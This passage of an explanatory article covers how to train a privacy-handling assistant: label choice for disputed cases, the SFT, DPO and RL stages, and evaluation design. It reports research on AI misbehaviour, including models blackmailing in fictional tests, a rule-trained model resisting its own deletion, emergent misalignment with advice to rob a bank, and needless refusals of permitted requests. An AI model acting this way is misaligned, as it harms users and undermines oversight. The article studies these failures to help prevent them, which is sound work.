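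The documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together. In the study's main safety experiment, which used scenarios much like Anthropic's blackmail test, adding the documents cut misbehaviour from 54% to 7% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 68% to 5% in another. With deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its specification before it answers, the rates for the same two models were 14% and 48%. The documents also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a comparable result by a factor of 10 to 60.

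The researchers then compared specifications and found that those explaining the values behind their rules generalised better than lists of rules. Models trained only on rules sometimes used them to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. Very general advice, such as to behave like an ethical human, worked less well than concrete guidance. For the assistant, these results favour a sentence like "health information goes only to people who need it for the purpose the patient gave it for" over either "never disclose a diagnosis" or "respect privacy". As The Decoder notes, the study covered only one kind of misalignment and did not test whether the effect survives RL.

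In a similar move, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it had reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI also said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles.

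The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations all lead to the same verdict, so neither a model nor a human reader learns what to do in difficult cases. He also points out that the five values often conflict. The complaint about overdetermined answers applies to any collection of clear cases. When a man openly says that he wants to find the woman he threatened, privacy, safety and the law all favour refusing, so the answer can't show which should take priority when they conflict. The paramedic's question about allergies is more instructive, because the values conflict and the right answer is still obvious. Developers who want to teach priorities can start with cases like this before they turn to disputed ones.

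### How far a wrong answer spreads

If a model infers general values from particular answers, it can also infer bad values from bad answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model they had trained to write insecure code began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect depends on how obvious the wrong answers are. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, a model generated 6,000 questions. It then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and looked plausible. Wang and colleagues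 fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave each copy 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Models trained on subtly or obviously wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and models trained on correct answers did not. One model, trained only on bad advice about cars, told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average, but this may be because the scoring counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those answers. It is safer to conclude that subtle errors are about as harmful as obvious ones.

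This matters for hard cases because their wrong answers are usually subtle. A reviewer will notice an answer that gives a stranger someone's home address, but may miss one that makes sensible remarks about confidentiality and then tells a teammate why a colleague is on leave. Bad reasons make the problem worse. An answer that correctly refuses the teammate "because we never discuss anyone's health" gives the assistant a rule that would make it wrongly refuse the person who processes sick pay. Developers can catch this by checking whether the stated reason gives the right verdict on the other half of the matched pair.

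An ordinary dataset with a few mistakes is much less dangerous than the sets in this experiment, in which every answer was wrong by design. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the share of incorrect ones. Training on data written by people produced broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. Training on only 200 good examples completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

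The likely mechanism behind these results is a set of features inside the model that correspond to characters, which connects the results to the stories about admirable AIs. Wang and colleagues found these features with a sparse autoencoder and called one of them a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

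On this account, a model that practises giving bad advice becomes more like the kind of character who would give it. Good answers could work the same way. A refusal that shows concern for the colleague and offers the teammate other help fits a considerate character, whereas a curt refusal could also come from an obstructive one. That would explain why richer answers generalised better in Anthropic's experiments, although Kutasov and colleagues did not look for such features.

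### Clean labels for unclear cases

When the parents ask for their adult daughter's diagnosis, no answer is right or wrong in the way that car advice is. The ten annotators split evenly, even though they know all the facts. The developers still have to decide how to handle the case in the dataset. One option, drawn from research on people, is to give unclear cases clean labels or leave them out.

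Psychologists call this *idealization*. In 2013, Giguère and Love found that people made better decisions about realistic examples after training on idealized ones. The idealized examples varied less within each category, were further from the boundary and came with consistent feedback, even though the categories in the test overlapped. Their explanation was that people recall only a few past examples when they make a decision, and not always the most relevant ones. If some of those examples are ambiguous, the decision becomes unreliable.

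Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, turned this explanation into a model. A learner chooses category A with probability

P(A) = S_A^γ / (S_A^γ + S_B^γ),

where S_A is the item's total similarity to the remembered examples of A, plus a constant for irrelevant memories, and S_B is the same for B. The exponent γ represents how much the learner can retrieve. Suppose an item is 20% more similar to A than to B. With γ = 4.8, the value that best fits Giguère and Love's participants, the learner chooses A only 71% of the time. With γ ten times as large, it chooses A more than 99.9% of the time. A learner with poor retrieval needs examples that make the difference in similarity bigger.

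Patil and colleagues computed the best sets of 20 training examples for both kinds of learner, then tried them on 600 people, who sorted lines into two categories by length. Lines near the middle of the range could belong to either category, so even a perfect judge would misclassify 21.6% of the test lines.

| Training examples | Predicted error, limited retrieval | Predicted error, near-perfect retrieval | Result in people |
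|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the boundary, consistent labels | 24.5% | 21.6% | Among the best two |
| Spread out, consistent labels | 26.1% | 21.6% | Among the best two |
| Random, labels as variable as in the test | 33.2% | 26.2% | Worse |
| Near the boundary, consistent labels | 39.7% | 21.6% | Worst |

People behaved like the learner with limited retrieval. Consistent labels did not help when all the examples lay near the boundary, even though 97% of participants could see which of two such lines was longer. The comparison between the spread-out set and the random one comes closest to testing labels alone, because both covered a range of lengths, and there consistent labels did help. The order of the examples was random throughout.

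A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the study, objected that the results don't prove that idealization is the best strategy. To keep the calculation manageable, Patil and colleagues had searched only training sets with consistent labels, so they could not have found that variable labels work better. The reviewer also noted that in real tasks, a teacher may not know how ambiguous an item is.

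Hornsby and Love (2014) ran a more realistic test with mammograms in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*. They trained one group only on images that an earlier rating study had found relatively unambiguous, and another group on a representative range. The first group was more accurate on a test with images of all kinds, but it had trouble with images very unlike those in its training.

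There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to language models. First, examples far from the boundary help because the learner's retrieval is limited. For the learner in the table with near-perfect retrieval, examples near the boundary were just as good, and Patil and colleagues regard most machine learning systems as learners of that kind. Second, a mammogram shows a tumour or it doesn't, so a clean label is closer to the truth than a doubtful one. But when people know all the facts and still disagree about the parents' request, a clean label only hides the disagreement.

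It may not even record the majority view. Suppose 60% of informed people would withhold a piece of information. If the developers ask ten of them, there is a 17% chance that most will favour disclosing it and a 20% chance that they will split evenly.

### Matching the spread of opinion

The alternative is to train the model on the votes themselves. If a share q of the annotators would withhold the diagnosis and the model gives that verdict a probability p, the loss is

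−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals q. A clean label sets q to 1 and pushes p towards certainty, however narrow the majority was. Training on the ten annotators' verdicts as ten separate examples gives the same average loss as training once on their vote share. Developers who leave conflicting labels in a dataset are therefore already training the model to match the spread, whether they mean to or not.

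The argument for doing this deliberately is that a model's answers should reflect disagreement among people. Senthilkumar and colleagues found that the answers of the models they tested in 2024 often didn't. When people were asked which was less ethical, posting amateur work on a piano forum or being angry with a boyfriend for being mistrustful, 80% chose the anger. The three small models in the study chose the piano post, with probabilities of 75% to 98%. GPT-4 chose the anger, but with a probability of 99.8%, so its answer would not have shown a user that one person in five disagreed.

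Fine-tuning on the Scruples vote shares made the models better at predicting how votes divide. On the longer anecdotes, the loss for these predictions fell by 24% to 32% in the three smaller models. On the short dilemmas, it fell by about 29% in two of them and by only 5% in the third. These models are old and small, and current ones may predict disagreement much better without special training. The vote shares also come from people who use one internet forum or do paid online tasks, and a hospital's patients might divide differently.

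A more basic problem is that an accurate prediction of opinion makes a bad rule for action. Nine of the ten annotators would refuse to tell the teammate about his colleague's illness. If the assistant learned to act in the same proportions, it would disclose the illness one time in ten, and a teammate who asked seven times would have a 52% chance of hearing about it. In the diagnosis case, half of all parents would get an answer and half would not, even if their situations were identical, which is hard to defend whatever one thinks of the parents' claim.

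The two kinds of label suit different questions. If a user asks whether parents should be able to learn an adult child's diagnosis, the assistant's answer should reflect that informed people are divided, and vote shares are a good way to teach this. But if the parents ask for the diagnosis, the assistant needs one consistent policy. The developers or the hospital must choose that policy and take responsibility for it, even if they have averaged the annotators' verdicts.

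Consistency doesn't require the answer to sound certain. The assistant's advice to the security architect is a useful model because it explained what was at stake on each side and left the decision to the people entitled to make it. If the developers choose to withhold the diagnosis, the example for the parents could read:

> I can't give you her diagnosis unless she agrees. I can hear how worried you are, and many people would say parents should be told. But she's able to decide who knows about her health, and I think that has to come first. I can ask her today whether she'd like the ward to speak to you. If she becomes too ill to decide for herself, the staff will need to talk to whoever can decide for her.

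This answer, unlike a bare "withhold", shows that the parents' worry counted but the patient's ability to decide outweighed it. If she is later unconscious, the assistant has some basis for seeing that this reasoning no longer supports withholding.

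## Placing the examples in the stages of training

Once the answers are written, developers have to decide which training stage to use each one in. Most developers begin with SFT, continue with preference pairs and end with RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL, gives the usual reasons. SFT comes first because it takes little compute and because RL has nothing to grade until the model can make a reasonable attempt. Preference training comes second because, without it, RL might sacrifice politeness or a safeguard for a slightly higher completion rate. RL comes last because it takes the most compute and is the most fragile stage.

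Documents about values can come earlier still, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that their effects weaken but persist through later training. To decide where borderline cases belong, developers also need to know how much each stage can still change a model's values.

### Stances after supervised fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of language models through training. They put together 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular points in training, a model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

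The main measure, *drift magnitude*, is the change in a stance's average probability from the start to the end of a stage. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability nears its highest or lowest point.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets meant to teach general helpfulness. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, and Alpaca of synthetic instructions and answers. Training on WildChat raised the smallest model's neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and they nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the same model's neutral answers but raised its supportive answers by 15 points.

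The datasets themselves differed in the same way. On these topics, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Most of the neutral WildChat examples were refusals rather than balanced answers. Nobody had chosen either dataset to teach a view on immigration, so developers who add general conversations to the assistant's SFT data may also be teaching it values.

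The researchers then continued training on preference pairs from UltraFeedback and another popular collection, HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with two other methods: PPO, a form of RL that uses a separate reward model, and SimPO, which is related to DPO but needs no reference model. They describe the resulting drift as minimal to none, which slightly understates it. With UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for action on climate change by 20 points and SimPO by 27. But most of the changes they report are smaller, and the stances from SFT largely persisted.

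### Pairs whose answers differ in values

The preference pairs may explain this. In most of them, both answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance the *value gap*. If this gap is close to zero, the model can learn to prefer one answer without learning anything about values, as with the assistant's two polite refusals to give out the woman's address.

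To test this, they had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it. In some runs they marked the supportive answer as better, and in others the opposing one. The table shows how many percentage points the favoured stance rose in the 3-billion-parameter model that had trained on WildChat.

| Method | Immigration, support favoured | Immigration, opposition favoured | Abortion, support favoured | Abortion, opposition favoured |
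|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| SimPO | 15 | 2 | 43 | 0 |
| DPO | 53 | 46 | 84 | 90 |

DPO could therefore change the model's stances a great deal when the answers disagreed. Bhatia and colleagues argue that it strengthens stances the model already leans towards and moves the model only partway towards unfamiliar ones. The immigration results roughly fit this account, but on abortion the model moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support.

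They attribute PPO's weak effect to its penalty for departing from the SFT model, and they found more drift when they reduced the penalty. The methods also differed in *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Compared with PPO and SimPO, the rate was 20 times as high for DPO and 40 times as high for SFT. These are common settings for each method, so the results are a fair guide to what developers will see in practice, but they don't prove that PPO can't change values.

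The results are also less clear for models trained on Alpaca before PPO. In these models, PPO increased opposition to immigration by 37 points, but *Value Drifts* prints identical drift magnitudes for two different models, so at least one set must be wrong.

### Does safety follow the same pattern?

Opinions on immigration are only loosely related to safe behaviour. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) describe a more direct comparison. They took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, applied Gemini's SFT but none of the later stages, and compared the resulting models with the ones Google had released.

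The two sets of models behaved very similarly. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and programming tasks on which a model could cheat. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

They warn against applying the result to other model families, or even to later versions of Gemini. One reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested that Google's safety RL might be weak, in which case leaving it out would make little difference, regardless of what RL can do elsewhere. Another asked how much of the behaviour was already there after pretraining, which the comparison doesn't show.

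Evidence from other models is mixed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never refused harmful requests, while their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably. This fits, although a published instruction-tuned model may also have had preference training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Portuguese-language model refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one attempt, the model learned its training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests when it wrote its own answers.

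In other cases, DPO mattered. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested OLMo 3.1, an open model, after each stage. After SFT, showing the model more examples of harmless requests being answered made it more willing to comply with harmful ones. This effect was no longer detectable after DPO, and RL changed the pattern little. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured an unwanted side effect of alignment training, in which models silently depart from the task they were given. In a controlled run, SFT contributed 8.7 percentage points of this effect and DPO another 11.5. So SFT often accounts for most of the change in a model's values, but developers can't assume that later stages have no effect on them.

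### Replacing an answer instead of deleting it

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that trying to remove a bad habit by deleting the SFT examples that teach it often works poorly.

Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, each time with a different set of answers. The model committed blackmail in a fictional test when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely did not when it was trained on the original Olmo answers. Since the prompts were the same, the difference came from the answers.

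The researchers then looked at the 540 prompts on which either set of answers involved role-play. Using Olmo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the blackmail, but dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that milder versions of the habit elsewhere in the data make up for the dropped answers, or that the remaining answers still suggest the same kind of character.

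Suppose the developers find that in many of their SFT examples, the assistant refuses to discuss anyone's leave, even with the person who processes sick pay. This result is a reason to replace those refusals with good answers rather than delete the examples. It is also a reason to examine the model that writes the answers, since its habits can carry over to the assistant.

### Eleven mixtures of two opinions

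Bhatia and colleagues changed the training method but did not vary the share of each opinion in small steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used Pew Research Center survey questions on which two American groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

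For each comparison, they trained on half of the questions, each in 25 different wordings, and kept the other half for testing. For the party comparison, this gave 100 questions and 2,500 training examples. They made eleven mixtures, with the share of examples giving the first group's answer rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In the first experiment, every stage before the last used an even mixture.

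The *agreement score* measures which group a model sides with:

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ is the number of questions on which the model's top answer matches the first group's, and n₂ the number on which it matches the second group's. The *amplification score* compares this with the share p of the first group's answers in the training data:

Amp = Agr − p if p is above 0.5, and p − Agr if p is below 0.5.

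For example, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on answers that were 60% Democratic. The model then gave the Democratic answer to about 72 of the 100 questions and the Republican answer to about 28. Its agreement score was 72/(72 + 28) = 0.72, and its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic answers, agreement was 0.26 and amplification was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14. In both cases, the majority party's answers were more common in the model's output than in its training data.

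Part of this comes from counting only the top answer. Suppose a model learned the most common answer among each question's 25 wordings. If 60% of the labels were Democratic and they were scattered at random, the Democratic answer would be the more common one on about 85% of the questions, so the model could score 0.85 just by reproducing its training data.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it. This check can also exaggerate the amplification. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an option and the model gives it a probability of 60%, the same as in its training data, the revised score counts the model as fully Democratic. But an assistant usually has to act on one answer, so the majority gains influence even if the model's probabilities match its training data.

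The table shows results in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Route | Amplification on trained questions | Amplification on new questions | Starting models that no final mixture could balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15 | −5 | 0 of 33 (after a second SFT) |
| SFT, DPO | 17 | −7 | At most 6 of 33 |
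| SFT, GRPO | 9 | −8 | At most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | −10 | 17 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 13 | −9 | 10 of 33 |

On questions the training data didn't cover, the models' preferences followed the mixture when one side's share of the examples was between 30% and 70%, then levelled off. Raising that share from 70% to 90% would therefore change these preferences little.

When the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, agreement stayed close to its level in the mixture and the amplification largely disappeared. Adding five times as many general knowledge questions to the SFT data did not remove the amplification.

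When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the models' preferences mostly reversed as well. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to choose certain option numbers. Their answers to new questions may therefore partly reflect a habit of picking high or low numbers rather than an opinion carried over from training.

### Which methods can undo a preference

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to undo existing preferences. They used SFT to make eleven versions of each model, ranging from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic. They then varied the mixture in the last stage and looked for one that would bring the agreement score back to 0.5.

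A second round of SFT brought every version to balance when between 40% and 60% of the answers came from the opposing group. DPO left much more of the earlier preference in place. After DPO on an even mixture, the models remained close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of the opposing group's answers to reach balance. When both DPO and GRPO followed SFT, many versions never reached balance.

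SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified the data least and best preserved the starting preference. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves a model so confident that its eight sampled answers are often the same, and the model learns nothing from GRPO when the answers in a group don't differ. A disguised request that would otherwise teach the assistant a lot in RL might therefore teach it little if DPO comes first.

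The learning rate for SFT was 40 times as high as for DPO and GRPO, the same ratio as between SFT and PPO in the study by Bhatia and colleagues. Part of SFT's power to reset a preference may come from these larger steps, so a developer who runs SFT with a very low learning rate shouldn't expect the same effect.

### Preferences that last from the first stage

Two models can give the same opinion at the end of training but differ in how easily pressure changes it. Liu and colleagues took 297 versions of each model and tried to push each one towards the other group's answers. They measured the *flip rate*, the share of answers that changed sides. Here are the results for OLMo-2-7B with three of the five kinds of pressure.

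| Pressure on the model | Clear preference, kept throughout | Clear preference, changed later | Neutral after the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to give the other group's answer | 6% | 7% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning on 40 opposing examples | 26% | 64% | 37% |
| Halving the parameter changes from the last stage | 2% | 38% | 11% |

Preferences that stayed the same from the first stage to the last were generally the hardest to dislodge. The last row is the least surprising, because weakening the stage that changed a preference should bring some of the old one back. The fine-tuning result is more worrying, because a model that later training has corrected may look the same as one that was right from the start, but a small amount of new data can undo the correction more easily. The other two models showed the same pattern for these three kinds of pressure, but the results of steering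 a model's internal activity directly varied between models.

Preferences also spread to other models. Liu and colleagues had pairs of models with opposite preferences answer ordinary reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. On the questions used to train the original models, the two models in each pair differed in agreement by an average of 63 percentage points. The smaller models differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, but in the expected direction, even though their training data contained no questions about opinions.

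### Which requests belong in which stage

These experiments suggest that the first stage matters. They provide much less evidence about clear and hard cases, because the opinions of rival groups are not easy and hard examples. A Republican answer is no closer to a category boundary than a Democratic one, and neither is wrong. Nobody seems to have trained one model with its borderline cases in SFT and another with the same cases in DPO or RL.

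*DT-Guard* (2026) comes closest. It describes a model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. After general training, its developers had the model attempt each example several times. If every attempt was wrong, they used SFT, because there was no good attempt for the model to prefer. If some were right and others wrong, they turned them into preference pairs for DPO. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.860 to 0.864 with the extra SFT and then to 0.878 with DPO. DPO helped most with requests, including those near the boundary between safe and unsafe. SFT always came before DPO and the two stages used different examples, so the figures don't show that DPO is better for hard cases in general.

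For the assistant, the evidence suggests the following plan.

| Stage | Requests | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Clear cases from every area, both halves of the sick-leave pairs, and the chosen answer to the parents | Fairly well for the importance of SFT; untested for the choice of cases |
| DPO | Pairs in which one answer protects someone's privacy and the other violates it or refuses needlessly | Fairly well, from tests on political opinions |
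| RL | Requests the assistant sometimes gets wrong, such as the disguised request for the address | Well for the need for mixed results; untested for values |

The most debatable choice is to put borderline cases into SFT rather than later training. If SFT contained only clear cases, the assistant might learn to withhold anything personal, and a balanced set of DPO pairs might not fully undo that. Including the sick-leave pairs in SFT shows it the exception from the start. Developers who want to begin with clear cases can split SFT into two rounds, but the second should include both clear and borderline cases, because it may overwrite much of what the assistant learned in the first.

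By the rule in *DT-Guard*, a request that the assistant always gets wrong belongs in SFT. None of the four requests fits that description, since even the address request drew 38 acceptable answers out of 64. That request suits DPO or RL, as long as earlier training hasn't made all the assistant's answers the same. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method in which SFT teaches the right initial behaviour and RL then penalises unsafe answers according to their severity. Such a method would penalise giving away the woman's address far more than revealing when a colleague will be back.

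The parents' request needs the most consistency between stages. If 60% of the SFT examples withhold a diagnosis and 40% disclose it, the assistant may withhold it much more often than 60% of the time, without anyone deciding that it should. The developers should settle the policy before SFT and keep to it in every later stage. If the hospital changes its policy afterwards, another round of SFT with rewritten answers is a better first attempt than a few preference pairs. That round should also include requests whose answers haven't changed, so that the assistant keeps answering them correctly.

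## Testing whether the order or the mix made a difference

Much of this plan rests on inference, so developers who follow it should check whether it works. Suppose they train one copy of the assistant on clear cases first and another on the same requests in random order, and the first copy leaks less. The order may explain the result, but so may other differences between the runs.

### Other explanations for a better score

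An assistant makes few mistakes on clear requests, whatever it has learned. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of research on people, concludes that performance during training is often an unreliable guide to lasting learning. Developers should therefore give both copies the same test after training and put little weight on their scores before then.

The last examples can also matter more than the first. Edmunds and colleagues questioned Spiering and Ashby's result because a hard-first schedule ends with clear cases. Elgaar and Amiri trained a small model on text sorted by the variety of its verbs, then trained another on the same text in reverse, and the late advantage disappeared. This shows that the direction mattered, but reversing the order changes both the beginning and the end, so it can't show which was responsible. Developers can instead finish every run with the same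 block of mixed examples and test the assistant before and after it. If the gap between runs closes after the block, it came from the most recent examples or was too fragile to matter.

Schedules may also differ in how much training they involve. Mordig and colleagues avoided this by giving every schedule the same number of updates. The amount of text also needs to be controlled, because *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that changing only the volume of training text changed the behaviour under study. This is a particular problem when comparing bare verdicts with reasoned answers, because reasoned answers are longer.

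### When late examples change the model less

The learning rate usually falls during training, so late examples move the parameters less. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, studied this with several schedules, including the common cosine schedule,

η(t) = η₀ [(1 + α)/2 + ((1 − α)/2) cos(πt/T)],

where η₀ is the highest rate, T the total number of steps and α the final rate divided by the highest. Their rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so α was 1/300. Leaving out the short warm-up at the start, the formula gives these values:

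| Training completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, as a share of the highest | 100% | 85% | 50% | 15% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

Adding up the learning rates over a stage gives a rough measure of how far that stage can move the model. If the developers divide training into three equal stages, the first gets 61% of the total, the second 33% and the last 6%. Borderline cases in the last stage therefore get about a tenth of the weight they would get in the first. Switching from clear-first to hard-first training under this schedule changes how much weight the borderline cases get as well as when the model sees them.

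Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text sorted from low to high quality. At a constant learning rate, sorted text gave a clearly lower loss than shuffled text, but the advantage shrank as they made the rate fall further or for longer. Benchmark scores followed this pattern less consistently. When they kept the rate constant and averaged the last few versions of the model, sorted text scored 50.95 and shuffled text 49.94. When they held the rate steady and then lowered it almost to zero, sorted text scored 50.34 and shuffled text 50.56. But sorted text scored 0.6 points higher under the cosine schedule, which also lowers the rate, and differences this small could be noise.

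A larger study, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), found in more than 250 runs that the best time to add mathematical text depended on how the learning rate changed. The study added a fixed amount of this text to a model's later training. Mixing it in early gave the lowest final loss on mathematics if the learning rate fell throughout, but saving it all for the end worked best if the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only near the end.

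Later training partly overwrites what a model learns from early examples. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, trained ten copies of a model, placing the same code-rich text in a different tenth of training for each. In one set of runs, where the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, the best place for the text was shortly before the drop. The sum of the learning rates therefore exaggerates the influence of the earliest examples.

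These experiments varied the quality or topic of pretraining text, not the difficulty of moral cases. But a falling learning rate scales down the updates from later examples in any kind of training, so developers should compare orders at a constant rate and then repeat the main comparison with the schedule they intend to use.

### What a test of values needs

Two models can describe their values the same way but act differently. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter when they assign ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another run, 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter,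 and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, both versions showed about the same knowledge of the charter and support for it.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of fine-tuning. Models followed the other five almost perfectly with or without the documents. On the two missing rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Testing only the five rules included in fine-tuning would have shown neither the benefit of the documents nor its limits. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on near-copies of its training situations was a poor predictor of its behaviour elsewhere.

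A test for the assistant could contain the following cases, all of them new.

| Kind of case | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A caller wants a public office's opening hours | Any error |
| Borderline | A payroll clerk and a teammate each ask about a colleague's unpaid leave | Leaks and needless refusals, separately |
| Disputed | A worried brother asks whether an adult patient is taking her medication | Quality of the reasoning, or accuracy about how opinion divides |
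| Unlike training | The assistant is preparing a staff rota and comes across a medical note | Whether it puts the illness in the rota |

The wording of the test matters as well. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) object that most moral tests leave out irrelevant details, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and end with a forced choice, so the model doesn't have to find the relevant features itself.

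Kilov and colleagues first had six models and a group of non-experts analyse 12 published dilemmas, and about 590 people compared the answers in pairs. Every model did at least as well as the non-experts. The researchers then used 12 new stories that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts and avoided loaded language. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the non-experts at identifying the relevant facts in these stories.

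The models are now old, and the two sets of stories may differ in other ways. The researchers also chose the best human answer to each story, which made the comparison harder for the models. Professional philosophers did no better than the non-experts in the second experiment, so the raters may not have been good at recognising expert reasoning. Still, burying the relevant fact is an easy precaution. A test message could discuss three meetings and a broken projector, then ask the assistant to "send over whatever's on file for Thursday's absences", rather than ask directly whether to reveal a colleague's diagnosis.

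### Scoring cases without an agreed answer

For disputed cases, developers can score the reasoning instead of the verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas with 23,018 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (a serious fault) to +3 (essential). An answer gets full marks if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

Suppose an answer to the parents' request is scored on whether it recognises the patient's right to decide (+3), acknowledges the parents' worry (+2), offers to ask the patient (+2) and avoids treating the parents as suspects (−3 if it doesn't). An answer that does everything except acknowledge the parents' worry gets 8 of the 10 points. An equally careful answer that reached the opposite verdict could score just as high. To check this, the benchmark's researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite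 conclusions to 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The absolute scores are less trustworthy. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underestimates models. Three leading models met only 68% to 72% of the criteria in their open-ended answers, but covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points when asked to write criteria themselves. Rewriting criteria that were too specific raised scores by 18.4 points on average. Developers should therefore use identical prompts and criteria for every version of the assistant and look only at the differences between versions. Listing relevant points is probably too easy a task to reveal those differences, since a model with 8 billion parameters covered 86% of the points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

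A model may also give a good explanation that has little to do with its decision. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Developers can test for it by changing the fact the assistant cites as its reason. If the assistant says it refused the teammate because he doesn't need the information for his work, it should answer when he does need it.

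The alternative is to have the assistant estimate how annotators would vote and compare its estimate with the real split. This requires many cases, because the split among ten annotators on an evenly divided question has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

### How many scenarios and runs

Suppose one order produces leaks in 3% of improper requests and another in 5%. The number of scenarios needed for each condition is

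n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

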